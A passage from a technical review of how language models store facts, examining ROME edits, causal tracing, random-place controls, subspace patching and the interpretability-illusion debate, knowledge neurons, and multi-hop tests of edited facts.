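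Some of the advantage may come from depth, however. The lookup layers come before the layers that turn the information into an answer, so a change there can affect every question format. The random MLP layers were not matched for depth, and some presumably came too late to have this effect. The experiment also used the same lookup layers for every athlete. It is good evidence that models have a stage for looking up facts, but it doesn't show that a particular athlete's sport is stored in a particular layer.

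Two studies of fact editing also report wins over random places:

- *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) describes a method that picks individual neurons to edit. When random neurons took their place, fewer edits succeeded, and the model was less able to use the new facts in related questions.
- *HiEdit* (2026) describes a method that chooses layers for each fact and makes many edits in sequence. On Llama-3-8B it did better than random layers, mainly in sparing other facts and preserving earlier edits.

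Neither comparison tests storage alone. A neuron that is inactive when the model reads "Eiffel Tower" contributes nothing to the layer's output, so changing its column would not affect the answer. Edits to random neurons could therefore fail because many of those neurons were inactive, whether or not the picked ones stored anything. In the *HiEdit* experiment, the method chose some layers, such as layer 13, for over 88% of the facts. The choice seems to depend more on the layer than on the fact, although the method also favoured different layers for music and for diseases.

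In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted invented personal details in chosen weights, so the right place to edit was known. A simple unlearning method restricted to those weights made the model forget the details well, and it preserved other details better than existing methods did. They did not test the same method on an equally large random set of weights, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the place from the effect of the method. The strongest existing method, SimNPO, worked nearly as well on e-mail addresses, although its changes were barely concentrated in the weights where the details had been planted (0.515, where chance is 0.5). Its main weakness was that more of the details came back after further training.

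### Choosing the random places

A control with only a few random places can't show much. If the flagged place is no better than the others, it still has a 1 in $n+1$ chance of beating $n$ random places, which is 25% with three random places and 5% with 19. Showing that edits at wrong places almost always fail takes more edits. In the example with 28 layers, edits at wrong layers had to fail about 97% of the time to reach even odds. To be reasonably confident of that failure rate, an experimenter would need to see about 90 such edits without a success. The model has only 27 wrong layers, so the experimenter would have to pool edits to several facts.

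Each random place should have as many parameters as the flagged one and overlap with it as little as possible. In one check, Lee and colleagues compared a flagged 80% of the weights with a random 80%. Two such sets share at least three quarters of their members, so similar results from both mean little. Random layers should also come from depths where an edit can work, because including the last layer, where ROME fails by design, makes any flagged layer look better by comparison. Random neurons should be ones that are active on the subject.

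The experimenter also has to tune the edit separately for places of different sizes. Wang and Veitch used a learning rate of 0.0001 when they trained all the heads and 0.002 for a single head, and noted that smaller sets benefited from higher rates. With one rate for every size, they might have missed the five heads that worked. A failed edit at a random place is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better search might have found an edit that worked.

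Different measures can pick different winners. When Datta and colleagues edited facts from ZSRE with R-ROME, a corrected version of ROME, the layers picked by tracing and the random layers compared as follows:

| Model | Measure | Layer picked by tracing | Average of three random layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Original question | 0.967 | 0.854 |
| GPT-2 XL | Reworded question | 0.747 | 0.592 |
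| GPT-2 XL | Unrelated facts unchanged | 0.961 | 0.970 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Original question | 0.858 | 0.820 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Reworded question | 0.704 | 0.769 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Unrelated facts unchanged | 0.942 | 0.799 |

In Gemma, editing the traced layer disturbed other facts less but carried over less well to new wordings. Wang and Veitch's results were similarly mixed. Their flagged heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers, but had none when the model wrote its own answers. They suggest that the flagged heads may be special for what the model "knows" but not for what it writes, and caution that the result is not rigorous evidence even for that.

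The experimenter should therefore choose the measures before running the edits, report all of them, and decide in advance how small a difference counts as a tie. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) compares flagged and random weights for making image classifiers forget a class, and sets this margin at 5 percentage points. On a standard set of ten classes, the difference fell within the margin for every class except frog, where the flagged weights trailed the random ones by 5.7 points.

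## Checking whether the edit uses a pathway the model normally uses

Edits at random places show how often an edit succeeds where nothing suggests that the model stores the fact, but not how it succeeds. An edit might change a signal that the layer was already sending to later layers, or create one in a layer that was sending none. Telling these apart requires looking at the hidden activation, the long vector that $W$ turns into the layer's output, because $W$ discards much of what this vector contains.

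### Replacing an activation along one direction

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, which overwrites an internal state with its value from another run. For example, one could copy an MLP layer's hidden activation from a run on "The Colosseum is in" into a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and see whether the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome".

Subspace patching replaces only part of the activation. In its simplest form, the researcher picks a direction $d$, a vector of length one in the space of hidden activations, and changes the activation along that direction only. With $k$ for the tower's key and $k'$ for the Colosseum's, the patched activation is

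$$k_{\text{patched}} = k + (d \cdot k' - d \cdot k)\, d$$

The patch replaces the tower's value along $d$ with the Colosseum's and changes nothing orthogonal to $d$. Researchers use this patch because models often seem to represent a concept as a direction that involves many neurons. They can find $d$ with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts $d$ by gradient descent until the patch has the desired effect on the output.

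The patch works only if the inputs produce activations that differ along $d$ and changing the activation along $d$ changes the output. Makelov and colleagues set these two conditions for any such intervention. A direction can meet both in a layer that contributes nothing to the answer.

Suppose a layer has two hidden neurons and returns one number, which later layers treat as a push from Paris towards Rome. Its output matrix is $W = (0 \;\; 1)$, so the output equals the activation of neuron 2. Neuron 1 is −1 for the Eiffel Tower and 1 for the Colosseum, while neuron 2 is 0 for both. Patching from the Colosseum into the Eiffel Tower then gives:

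| What the patch replaces | Activation afterwards | Push towards Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Neuron 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both neurons, the whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1) | 1 |

Neuron 1 distinguishes the two landmarks but cannot affect the answer, because it lies in the null space of $W$, the set of directions that $W$ maps to zero. Neuron 2 is a dormant pathway, meaning that it could change the answer but its value does not vary across these inputs. The diagonal direction $d$ combines the two neurons. The tower's value along $d$ is $-1/\sqrt{2}$ and the Colosseum's is $1/\sqrt{2}$, so replacing the tower's value with the Colosseum's adds $\sqrt{2}\,d = (1,1)$ to the activation. The patch therefore writes half of the landmarks' difference in neuron 1 into neuron 2.

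The two parts of $d$ need not have equal weight. If the null-space part has weight $\cos\varphi$ and the dormant part has weight $\sin\varphi$, the push is proportional to $\cos\varphi \sin\varphi$, which is largest when the weights are equal. A search that rewards a larger effect will therefore tend towards an even mixture of the null-space part, which differs between inputs, and the dormant part, which changes the output.

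### A direction in a layer that does no work

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a direction in GPT-2 small, using the kind of name task that Zhang and Nanda had used to compare noise with replaced names. The model has to pick the name that appears only once in the text, and earlier research had worked out how it does this. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it. MLP layer 8 is between the two groups, and the earlier research found no significant contribution from it.

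They trained one direction in the hidden activation of MLP layer 8 and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They then patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the two names, using names, objects, places and a sentence template held out of training. The main score is the percentage by which the patch reduces the right name's logit lead over the wrong name. At 0% the lead is unchanged, and above 100% the wrong name is ahead on average. The table also gives the share of sentences in which the model switched to the wrong name.

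| Patch | MLP layer 8: lead removed | MLP layer 8: answers switched | Residual stream: lead removed | Residual stream: answers switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Replacing the MLP layer's activation along only the learned direction removed nearly half of the right name's lead, but replacing the whole activation slightly increased the model's confidence in that name. Removing the direction's null-space part eliminated most of its effect, although that part has no effect by itself. The direction's two parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the even mixture that the algebra predicts.

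The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect in both comparisons. The stream has no single matrix $W$ after it, so Makelov and colleagues defined its null space as the directions that the three name-copying heads can't respond to. They also argue that the stream is more trustworthy than an MLP layer because everything that earlier components contribute at a token passes through the stream, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP layer by staying in the stream.

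Larger subspaces did not solve the problem. Patching 100 directions at once in MLP layer 8 removed 62% of the lead, but separating the null-space parts from the rest and patching both reduced this to 17%.

They also replaced the layer's weights with random ones, scaled to give outputs of the same size. A random layer might have spoiled the model's text, so they left the real layer running and added to its output only the change that the patch made in the random layer's output. In the random layer, DAS found a direction that reduced the lead even more than the direction in the real layer did. They give no figure for this test, but the result fits their view that such directions depend more on a layer's position than on what it has learned.

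Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between a component that writes a signal to the residual stream and a component that uses it. Each combines a hidden direction that produces the signal with a null-space direction that distinguishes the inputs. The first exists because the layer's output matrix $W$ has full rank, so some hidden direction produces any given output. For the second, the null space is large. In GPT-2 small, $W$ maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 outputs, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total. The layer also receives the signal from the residual stream, and the nonlinearity seems to preserve enough of it to distinguish the inputs. When they compared the geometry of activations before the nonlinearity with that of their null-space parts afterwards, a straight line fitted the relation with an $R^2$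 of about 0.8 or more in every layer but the first.

### From directions to rank-one edits

To connect these patches with fact editing, Makelov and colleagues tested them in GPT-2 XL. They used 40 pairs of CounterFact facts that the model recalled correctly, with the same relation in each pair, such as the locations of two landmarks. For each pair, they trained a direction at the subject's last token, in one MLP layer at a time, to make the model give one subject's answer for the other. These patches often changed the answer. The effect disappeared when they removed the direction's null-space part, and replacing the layer's whole hidden activation barely affected the gap between the two answers.

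Any such patch can be converted into a rank-one edit. The patch changes the layer's output for the tower by $(d \cdot k' - d \cdot k)\,Wd$. A rank-one update makes exactly the same change to the output for $k$ if its column is this vector and its row $b^\top$ satisfies $b^\top k = 1$. Although the update acts on every token and the patch on only one, Makelov and colleagues found negligible differences between their effects on the model's answers.

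The link also runs from edits to interventions, though only approximately. For a given ROME edit, they looked for a vector $g$ such that subtracting $(g \cdot q)\,g$ from every hidden activation $q$ would have nearly the same effect. Here $g$ can have any length, because a patch with a direction of length one was too weak to match ROME. The intervention changes the layer's output by

$$-(g \cdot q)\, W g$$

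To imitate ROME, $Wg$ has to point along $v - Wk$, the vector that ROME adds, and $-g \cdot q$ has to follow ROME's switch value $s(q)$. A single $g$ can meet both conditions because adding a vector from the null space of $W$ to $g$ can change $g \cdot q$ without changing $Wg$. The null-space part of $g$ can therefore determine which inputs trigger the change.

In layers 20 to 35, the interventions came close to ROME on every measure that Makelov and colleagues used, including the rewrite score and the total change to the layer's output. When they removed the null-space part of $g$, all the rewrite scores fell below 0.001. They didn't rescale the rest of $g$, so this result doesn't rule out that a rescaled version could reproduce the edit.

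A rank-one edit can write a new key–value pair into any matrix $W$, and the edited layer can detect the subject through features that the old $W$ mapped to zero. The unedited layer may therefore have received a clear representation of the Eiffel Tower and passed on nothing about it. The key $(0,0,1)$ in the earlier worked example is an extreme case because it lies entirely in the null space of $W$. Makelov and colleagues propose that this mechanism explains why Hase and colleagues found that edits work in layers where causal tracing shows only a weak effect.

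A layer may store information about the subject even if an edit there relies on the null space. A layer that stored "Paris" would probably also receive a key with a large null-space part, and ROME could use it in the same way. Replacing the whole activation is more informative about storage because it measures what the layer normally contributes. But the replacement can have a small effect even in a layer that stores part of the fact, if several other layers supply the rest.

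Makelov and colleagues do not treat ROME's edits as spurious. A patch is meant to explain the unmodified model, so it fails if it opens a dormant pathway, whereas an edit is meant to change the model and may do so by any route. They consider it a mistake to assume that the edit worked because the layer stored the fact. They add that they compared ROME with their interventions only by rewrite score and by how much the layer's outputs changed, and that a fuller comparison would include other facts that should change with the edited one.

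### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call a direction like the one in MLP layer 8 an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary along null-space directions, so a good description of how a network represents something will usually have a null-space part, and the test would reject good explanations along with bad ones.

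Their example is a toy network that Makelov and colleagues had used themselves. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and returns twice the second plus the third, which is $x$. The third value carries the signal, so $(0,0,1)$ should be the right direction to patch. Removing its null-space part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives 5 with the full direction, as it should, but 1.8 with the remainder. The increase in output falls from 4 to 0.8, so by this test 80% of the effect of the right direction is illusory.

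The 80% loss depends on scale, however. The remainder has a length of only about 0.45, and Wu and colleagues patch with it at that length. They state that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network, rescaling the remainder to length one removes the loss, and the patch gives 5 again. The rescaled test still can't tell the two directions apart, because the misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ also gives 5 after the same treatment. The network returns a single number, so only one direction is at right angles to the null space, and both candidates reduce to it. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test is fair. The test could distinguish directions better in GPT-2 small, where removing the null-space part reduced the MLP direction's effect by 71% and the residual-stream direction's effect by 9%.

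Wu and colleagues also object that the evidence from the name task is weak. The direction in MLP layer 8 switched the answer in only 4.2% of cases, on a task that GPT-2 small gets right about 91.6% of the time. They regard this as a failure to find anything. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% would remove half of its lead without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that models spread such signals over several components. Three components that each removed half the lead would together reliably switch the answer.

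When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they switched about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer, and they too concluded that the MLP layer carries hardly any information about the order of the names. The two groups disagree about whether a partial effect in the MLP layer is a misleading discovery or no discovery.

Wu and colleagues' objection to the factual experiment is more relevant to editing. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues suspect that many directions could pass this test without generalising to other facts, because it only requires the model to return the other subject's answer. They would train on many examples and test on new ones. This is a reasonable criticism of using DAS to explain a model, but it does not defend the storage claim, because ROME also fits its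 new value to one fact. If success on a single fact is too easy to be informative for a learned direction, it is also too easy for a rank-one edit.

A deeper disagreement concerns layers whose parts cancel each other out. In the two-neuron example, one could say that the layer has two active directions, $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(-1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, which both distinguish the landmarks and affect the output, but whose effects cancel exactly. A patch along one of them would then reveal a real pathway whose effect another pathway normally cancels. Wu and colleagues lean towards such readings, and say that well-supported cases would be interesting evidence of latent causal structure.

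Makelov and colleagues say they can't rule this out for any given layer. They consider it unlikely because the effect appears even with random weights, and because every MLP layer between two communicating components would need pathways that cancel almost exactly. Which description is right matters little for the storage claim. Under both, the whole layer adds nothing towards Rome or Paris in the unedited model, so it is not the source of the original answer.

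### Learned interventions that exceed the whole activation

The effect of replacing a whole state is a reference for judging any trained intervention. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use this reference to measure how far learned patches overstate what a network does. If a state is split into orthogonal directions, the effects of patching each direction add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole state. So patching one direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the combined effect of the other directions opposes it.

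Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two states and $w$ the direction in which the output is most sensitive to the state. A patch along $d$ changes the output by about $(d \cdot \Delta)(d \cdot w)$, and the largest possible effect is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(w \cdot \Delta + \|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\right)$$

With $\Delta = (1,0)$ and $w = (1,1)$, replacing the whole state has an effect of 1. The best single direction lies halfway between the two vectors and has an effect of 1.21, while the direction at right angles to it has an effect of −0.21. If $w$ is $(0,1)$ instead, replacing the whole state has no effect, but the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this case. Replacing a single direction can therefore overstate the effect even where the network does transmit the signal, and a dormant pathway is the extreme case.

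Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the inflation in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion weights. They patched the last state before the output, where replacing the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. DAS, trained in the usual way to make the other input's answer more probable, exceeded this effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large across models. When they changed only the training objective, so that DAS was trained to match the effect of replacing the whole input instead of to maximize the effect, the median result was within 3% of that target.

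Tanyel and Ayvaz compared patches inside the six smallest models, at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence position. Patching a learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of them, or 90%. At 4,300 combinations, patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, even together with another part of the sentence, yet patching the learned direction still changed the output. The median of these effects was 4% of the effect of changing the whole input, but one in ten was above 43%. Much of the excess over the whole state came from attention, because a learned direction can make later layers attend more to a position than they would on either input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held attention fixed at its normal pattern, 58% of the total excess disappeared.

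All these patches were in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend searching. Patching the direction they found there also removed more of the lead (140.7%) than patching the whole state did (123.6%). They confirmed in other ways that the model uses this direction, but the excess means that the size of a learned effect is a poor guide to what the network does by itself.

The problem gets worse when the search has more freedom. DAS is part of causal abstraction, a framework in which researchers match parts of a network's state to the variables of a simpler model and use patches to test the match. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated, a match no longer distinguishes one hypothesis about the network from another. They also quote the developers of the CausalGym benchmark, who noticed that DAS finds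 effects even in a newly initialised model that has learned nothing.

These experiments replaced activations instead of changing weights, and Tanyel and Ayvaz caution that the numbers don't apply to editing. But the reasoning about objectives does apply to ROME, because a high probability of "Rome" after the edit mostly reflects the loss at which ROME's search stops.

### Running the checks on an edit

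Someone who wants to know whether an edit at layer L relied on an existing pathway can run three checks.

1. **Remove the null-space part.** Express the edit as an intervention on the hidden activation, as Makelov and colleagues did, and split its vector into the part that $W$ maps to zero and the rest. Then repeat the intervention with only the rest, both at its own length and rescaled. If the effect vanishes, the intervention recognised the subject by features that had no influence on the layer's old output. If it survives, the layer was already varying along a direction that matters, though this could still be a direction that has nothing to do with the subject's city.

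2. **Replace the whole activation.** At the subject's last token, put in the hidden activation from a subject with a different answer, such as the Colosseum. This involves no training, so nobody can tune it to succeed. The right measure is the gap between the two answers' raw scores, because a layer that supplies part of the fact may shrink the gap without changing the answer. In the toy model where six layers each add 2 points to Paris, suppose that the same layers add 2 points each to Rome for the Colosseum. Replacing the activation of one of them takes 2 points from Paris and gives 2 to Rome, so the lead of Paris falls from 12 points to 8. If no single layer has an effect, one can patch several neighbouring layers together, but a positive result then applies only to the group.

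3. **Repeat the edit with random weights.** Give a copy of the layer random weights of the same scale, keep the real layer running, and add only the change that the edit makes in the copy's output. Randomising $W$ alone tells us little about ROME, since its added vector and its switch don't depend on what $W$ has learned. Randomising the input matrix as well tests whether an untrained layer at that depth could recognise the subject. If the edit works about as well in the copy, its success is no evidence about the weights of the real layer. Makelov and colleagues ran this check only on the name task, so for facts the outcome is a prediction.

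## Testing the method on grammar and on the fact's consequences

The checks so far held the fact fixed and varied the place of the edit, the direction of the patch or the weights. Researchers have also applied the same method to things other than facts, such as rules of grammar. If a method locates grammar as readily as facts, its success with facts may have little to do with how models store them. Other researchers have tested whether an edited fact has the consequences that a fact learned in training would have.

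### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) made the storage claim more specific. They hypothesised that MLP layers store facts and that a handful of "knowledge neurons" express each one, which critics later called the knowledge-neuron thesis. They studied BERT, a 12-layer model with 36,864 MLP neurons that was trained to fill in blanks, using prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".

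They scored each neuron at the position of the blank with a technique called integrated gradients. Let $P(w)$ be the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is $w$, and let $\bar w$ be its normal activation. The score is

$$\text{score} = \bar w \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar w)\, d\alpha$$

The integral adds up the effect on the probability as the activation rises from zero to its normal value. For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least 20% of the highest score. To filter out neurons that respond to syntax or to particular words, they then kept only those that recurred across most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. The average is small partly because they adjusted the share of prompts in which a neuron had to recur until the average fell between two and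 five.

Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, compared with 1.47% for neurons picked by their activation alone. Doubling the activations of the first group raised that probability by 31.17%. Dai and colleagues concluded that these neurons affect whether the model expresses the fact, and presented this as evidence about how transformers store knowledge.

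The suppression result is weaker evidence than it looks. For a single neuron, the integral works out to

$$\text{score} = P(\bar w) - P(0)$$

which is exactly the loss in probability when the neuron is set to zero. Dai and colleagues therefore selected neurons whose removal should lower the probability, and then found that removing them lowered it. The test isn't entirely circular, since they removed several neurons at once and required them to recur across prompts. But it would have come out much the same if the neurons had only passed on an answer that lower layers had retrieved.

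Dai and colleagues also used the neurons to change facts. From each neuron's column of $W$, they subtracted the embedding of the old answer, and then they added eight times the embedding of the new one. Every column changes by the same vector, so the edit is a rank-one update in each layer it touches. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and in none when they changed the same number of random neurons instead. Many of those random neurons may have been inactive at the blank, as in the random-neuron controls of other editing studies.

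Some of the neurons were shared between facts. Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, had 1.23 neurons in common on average, about 30% of the total. Facts with different relations had almost none in common.

### Two neurons for grammatical number

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on grammar. They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". They blanked out the determiner ("this", "that", "these" or "those") and treated it as the answer. The 1,000 pairs of this type contained 283 combinations of determiner and noun. They put each combination into all 1,000 sentences and searched for its neurons in BERT.

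The method identified one neuron, number 1094 in layer 9 (counting from 0), for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". One figure's caption gives the number as 1004, almost certainly a misprint, since the text and the full lists of neurons have 1094. The neuron for singular determiners, number 2096 in layer 10, was less consistent, appearing in 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% with "that" according to one figure, and in 88% and 81% according to the full list.

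Niu and colleagues found one neuron for each grammatical number partly because they excluded a neuron in layer 11. That neuron came up in 92% of combinations with "this" and 90% with "that", but they excluded it because it also responded strongly in 3% of those with "these". When the model had to choose the noun instead of the determiner, they listed more than 20 neurons for each number.

Grammar and facts looked alike on every measure of localisation tested. One measure compares how the scores are spread over the neurons for different prompts, on a scale from 0 for unrelated patterns to 1 for identical ones. It ranged from 0.55 to 0.67 for eight types of determiner agreement and from 0.26 to 0.68 for eight factual relations. The neurons identified for grammar and those identified for facts were in the top layers.

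When Niu and colleagues set the plural neuron to zero, plural determiners became less probable and most singular ones more probable. The same happened with words the search had not used, such as "two", "several" and "every". But the change rarely altered which determiner BERT preferred. Even in the most affected of four types of sentence, BERT's accuracy fell only from 100% to 94.8%. Results for facts were also weak. Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

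Suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less probable. This word can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it occurs more often with plural nouns. "Any", "all" and "unified" showed smaller effects of the same kind. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words occur together and does not represent a grammatical rule.

### ROME edits to capitals, occupations and verbs

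Niu and colleagues then tested ROME for two expected consequences of an edit. The first is symmetry. If the capital of Canada is now Rome, then Rome is the capital of Canada. The second is that the new fact should hold when reworded. If an edit changes Anaxagoras's field of work from philosophy to linguistics, the model should also describe him as a linguist.

| Model | Edited relation | Edit succeeds | Test of the consequence | Passes the test |
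|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Field of work | 99.82% | Synonym | 52.35% |
| GPT-2 XL | Is the capital of | 96.37% | Symmetry | 23.71% |
| GPT-2 XL | Has the capital | 99.79% | Symmetry | 25.17% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Field of work | 100% | Synonym | 58.36% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Is the capital of | 100% | Symmetry | 33.40% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Has the capital | 100% | Symmetry | 33.64% |

The low symmetry scores follow from how ROME works. The edit attaches a new vector to the key for "Canada", but a sentence that begins "Rome is the capital of" produces the key for "Rome", which barely triggers the update. This failure counts against the storage claim only if the model normally uses one record for both directions. If it stores "Canada, capital, Ottawa" and "Ottawa, capital of, Canada" separately, even an edit to the correct record for Canada would fail the symmetry test. Meng and colleagues had warned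 that each direction needs its own edit. Settling this would require measuring how often an unedited model that completes one direction correctly also completes the other.

The synonym test is harder to explain away, because "Anaxagoras" produces nearly the same key in both sentences. The new vector is present in both, but later layers turn it into "linguistics" much more reliably than into "linguist". An edit that changed the model's representation of Anaxagoras's field should affect both words. Still, this result concerns the new value that ROME's search found, and is weak evidence about where the old value was stored.

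Niu and colleagues also edited GPT-2 XL so that it continued "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The error carried over to other sentences about the authors, but the model still wrote "The pilots near the dancers are". They see this as a failure to change the rule of agreement. In a test on facts, the same pattern would count as a success, since the edit changed one subject and left similar ones alone.

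Causal tracing didn't separate grammar from facts either. The early and late regions of Meng and colleagues' traces blurred together on grammar. Niu and colleagues report that many traces of facts look equally blurred, so the two-region pattern is not a reliable sign that the model is looking up a fact.

### Does success on grammar count against storage?

The grammar results may be false positives, which would show that the methods succeed where no fact is stored, or it may be that grammar is also stored in the MLP weights and the methods found it there. Dai and colleagues had already written that their search applies to other types of knowledge, so they could accept the plural neuron as another success.

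This reply is somewhat persuasive. Grammar can serve as a negative control only if we know that the model does not store grammatical number in those neurons, and nobody knows that. Edits at random layers do not have this problem.

But the reply doesn't restore the evidence for storage. The search ranks neurons by their influence on whichever word the model predicts, so some neurons will rank highest whether the model looked the word up, derived it from a rule or copied it from earlier in the text. A short list of neurons is about as likely in each case, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The same reasoning weakens Niu and colleagues' suggestion that one mechanism may handle both grammar and facts, because a search that finds influential neurons for any word can give similar results even when the mechanisms differ.

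The edit to "the authors" is more informative. GPT-2 XL writes "are" after "the authors" and after "the pilots", presumably because it has learned something general about plural subjects. It probably didn't have a separate entry for each noun. Yet ROME produced an exception for "the authors" alone, as it does for the Eiffel Tower. This is a single example, and the model could conceivably have an entry for every common noun, but the result fits the algebra of rank-one updates, which can write a new key-value pair where none existed.

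Defenders can also reply that a neuron with a weak effect, such as one that changes 5.2% of answers, could still hold part of the information. Dai and colleagues noted that controlling a widely distributed fact may require changing more neurons. The drop in "scattered" doesn't show that the plural neuron follows superficial cues, because a neuron that represented the idea of several separate things would have the same effect. We can't tell from word frequencies which description is right.

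### Whether the patterns count as knowledge

Niu and colleagues' main conclusion is that MLP weights store "token expression patterns", which do not amount to knowledge. They argue that someone who knows a fact can replace a term with an equivalent one without changing whether the statement is true, which edited models often fail to do.

Whether a model knows a fact is a separate question from whether a particular layer stores it. Suppose a layer contained a term that returned a "Paris" vector for the Eiffel Tower but failed whenever someone called it "the tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built". Most philosophers would hesitate to call this knowledge, but the storage claim would still be true of that layer. A model could also use a fact flexibly in every way Niu and colleagues ask for while spreading it over twenty layers, and the storage claim would then be false of each layer.

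Dai and colleagues had left open whether transformers can reason with their stored facts. The failures that Niu and colleagues found therefore count more against calling those facts "knowledge" than against the thesis that neurons store them. A more useful test of the storage claim is whether an edited fact behaves differently from one the model learned in training. If ROME replaces the value in the model's own entry for a fact, the model should be able to use the new fact in every way it could use the old one.

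### Questions that need two facts

If the Eiffel Tower moves to Rome, it also moves to Italy. Questions that require this kind of inference are called multi-hop questions. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how well GPT-J answers them after ROME edits at different layers.

One of their questions is which country the tallest building in the world is in. The answer depends on two facts, that the tallest building is the Burj Khalifa and that the Burj Khalifa is in the United Arab Emirates. An edit can change the first fact, so that the tallest building is the Eiffel Tower and the answer becomes France, or the second, so that the Burj Khalifa is in Spain. They tested 240 questions with an edited first fact and 359 with an edited second fact, and had the model answer without writing out its reasoning. The table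 gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Layers edited | First fact edited: asked directly | First fact edited: two-step question | Second fact edited: asked directly | Second fact edited: two-step question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 |

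Early edits work best when the edited fact comes first, and late edits work best when it comes second, even though late edits are much worse at changing the fact itself. He and colleagues' explanation is that the model has to identify the intermediate building early enough to leave layers for the second lookup, and by then it has already passed layer 5.

The best layer to edit therefore depends on the question used to test the edit. An experimenter who judged edits by the first kind of two-step question would place the fact near layer 5, and one who used the second kind would place it near layer 20. Both would have measured which later steps can still use a vector added at that depth, not where the fact is stored.

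Writing the same fact into six layers raised the average score on two-step questions from 16.1% to 31.6%, but it also damaged the model. On CounterFact, the model still got 76.3% of neighbouring facts right after an edit at layer 5, but only 17.0% after the six-layer edit, which also made its text repetitive.

Comparing edited models with the unedited one gives more direct evidence about storage. In a separate count, GPT-J answered 121 two-step questions correctly before editing, 85 after edits to the first fact at layer 5, and 28 after edits at layer 20. If each fact had been a single key-value pair at layer 5 and ROME had only replaced the value, the score should have stayed about the same. The drop suggests that edited facts differ from learned ones, but the evidence is rough because the counts do not match the percentages in the main results (28.3% of 240 is 68, not 85), and the unedited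 model may have recalled some answers directly instead of combining two facts.

He and colleagues also explain why late edits generalise poorly. For 500 edits, they compared the subject's key in the original prompt with its key in a reworded prompt. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. The reworded key therefore triggers the update less strongly at later layers. The keys alone can thus make edits generalise better at some layers than at others, wherever the model stores its facts. This doesn't explain the peak at layer 18 that Meng and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL, since GPT-J shows a steady decline.

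An edit may change the place where a fact is stored and still fail a multi-hop test. *EngramEdit* (2026) updates facts in a lookup memory whose entries are activated by short sequences of words in the text. On 3,000 questions with two to four steps, its accuracy rose substantially when the model wrote out its reasoning, probably because the written steps contained the words that activate the updated entries. The location of these facts is known, yet the model still has trouble using them when it must answer immediately. Scores also depend on what else an editor changes. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports that jointly editing the other facts in the chain gave scores 9.4% higher than the best competing method on a sample of 200 questions.

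### Negated questions and true-or-false questions

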